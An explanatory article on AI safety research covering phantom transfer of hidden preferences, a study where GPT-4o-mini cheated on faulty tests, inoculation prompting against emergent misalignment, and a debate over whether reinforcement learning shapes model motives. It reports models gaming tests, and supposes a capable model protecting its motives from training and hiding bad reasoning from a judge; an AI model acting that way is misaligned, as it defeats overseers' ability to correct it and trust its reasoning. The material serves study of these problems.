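Data that look neutral may also contain clues that a more careful reader would find. In a related method called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and filters remove any answer that seems to reveal the preference. The preference can still pass to students built on a different model from the teacher's. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the text, and people and language models could often identify them. Such traces would explain why phantom transfer works across models when lists of numbers mostly don't.

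### Honest answers written under a cheating instruction

A model's instructions can also affect its answers more visibly. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass every test only by treating the incorrect one as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. They told the model to pass the tests even if this meant cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time.

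For each problem, they then sampled ten answers and kept one that didn't cheat. They had a language model check the selected answers, then inspected the data by hand and found two or three cheats that the model had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.

The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways, using the same honest answers both times. When they left the cheating instruction in the prompt, the model cheated less after training. When they deleted the instruction, it cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

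This probably happened because the answers included the model's written reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% included a plan to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In one example, the model noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered working around it, and then wrote a correct program. Training on such a passage without the instruction teaches the model to think about passing faulty tests when nobody has asked it to.

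Subliminal learning may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had often cheated before the training, cheated less. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

Readers of the post suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, to show how much the reasoning matters. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable but did not report running it. They confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that the effect explains cheating by leading models today.

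### Instructions that keep a behaviour from spreading

Inoculation prompting is based on the idea that if deleting an instruction can spread a behaviour, adding one may limit its spread. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then remove it when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The trained model answered unrelated English prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then trained another copy on the same answers but put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish ones. When tested without that instruction, this copy reliably answered in French and never in Spanish. Putting a similar instruction before the French answers had the opposite effect.

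Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so the model has less reason to change its general behaviour. A simple calculation fits this. Training on an example raises the answer's internal score θ in proportion to

$$\frac{d\ln p}{d\theta} = 1 - p$$

where *p* is the probability the model already gives the answer. If a Spanish reply has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If an instruction raises that probability to 98%, the push is only 0.02. The same reasoning could explain the honest programmers, because thoughts about passing faulty tests are more surprising once the cheating instruction has gone.

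The method also works on a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced these answers, while the model still learned to write insecure code. A longer prompt that described the model's code as often containing a subtle error also worked. It had no such benefit when the researchers replaced that description with a harmless remark and kept the rest almost the same, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

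Inoculation doesn't erase the unwanted behaviour. Inoculated models could still give harmful answers outside programming when later given certain prompts, including "You write secure code". The model may have learned to show the trait only in certain contexts, and tests that use neutral prompts would miss most of it. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it less likely to learn a second trait, writing in capital letters, and the researchers don't know why.

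These experiments used fixed answers. For reinforcement learning, Azarbal and others developed a related method called recontextualisation. The model answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers paired with a more permissive instruction. According to Tan and colleagues, this can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards.

### Do models explore motives as well as actions?

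In 2026, some safety researchers used results like these to argue that reinforcement learning explores both a model's actions and its motives. They use "motives" to mean high-level internal features that influence behaviour across many situations, without implying that the model feels anything. A model might pass a test by a dubious route while treating the task as a confusing request for help or as a chance to exploit a flaw, and if the actions are the same, so is the reward.

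Reward therefore constrains motives less than actions. It similarly left the CoinRun agents' goals open, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The new proposal is to influence which motives are active while the model is earning its reward, for example with prompts, by filtering its reasoning, or by adjusting its internal activity. If developers block an action that earns high reward, training favors ways around the block. Changing the motive need not reduce the model's reward, so the proponents expect training to push against it less.

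They worry that a capable model could itself use the same freedom to protect chosen motives from change during training, by expressing them while earning high rewards.

Whether rewarded motives become stronger is disputed. A reader of the post by Azarbal and colleagues pointed out that rewarding an answer clearly makes its written reasoning more likely, but doesn't necessarily strengthen the hidden process that first produced that reasoning. Training favours whatever change most easily makes the written words more probable.

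The proponents acknowledge that no experiment has yet separated the effect of motives from the effect of actions or from related mechanisms such as inoculation. Motives might be only a human interpretation of patterns in behaviour. The perfect-labels experiment can't settle this, because its training data contained explicit thoughts about tests, and imitating those thoughts alone may increase cheating.

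The motives a model states may also not be the ones that drive its behaviour. Training it to describe itself as helpful might change only the description, and prolonged reinforcement learning might teach it to rationalise, giving kind reasons for actions that have other causes. If a judge rewards good motives in the written reasoning, this could get worse, since the model could earn the reward by hiding bad ones.
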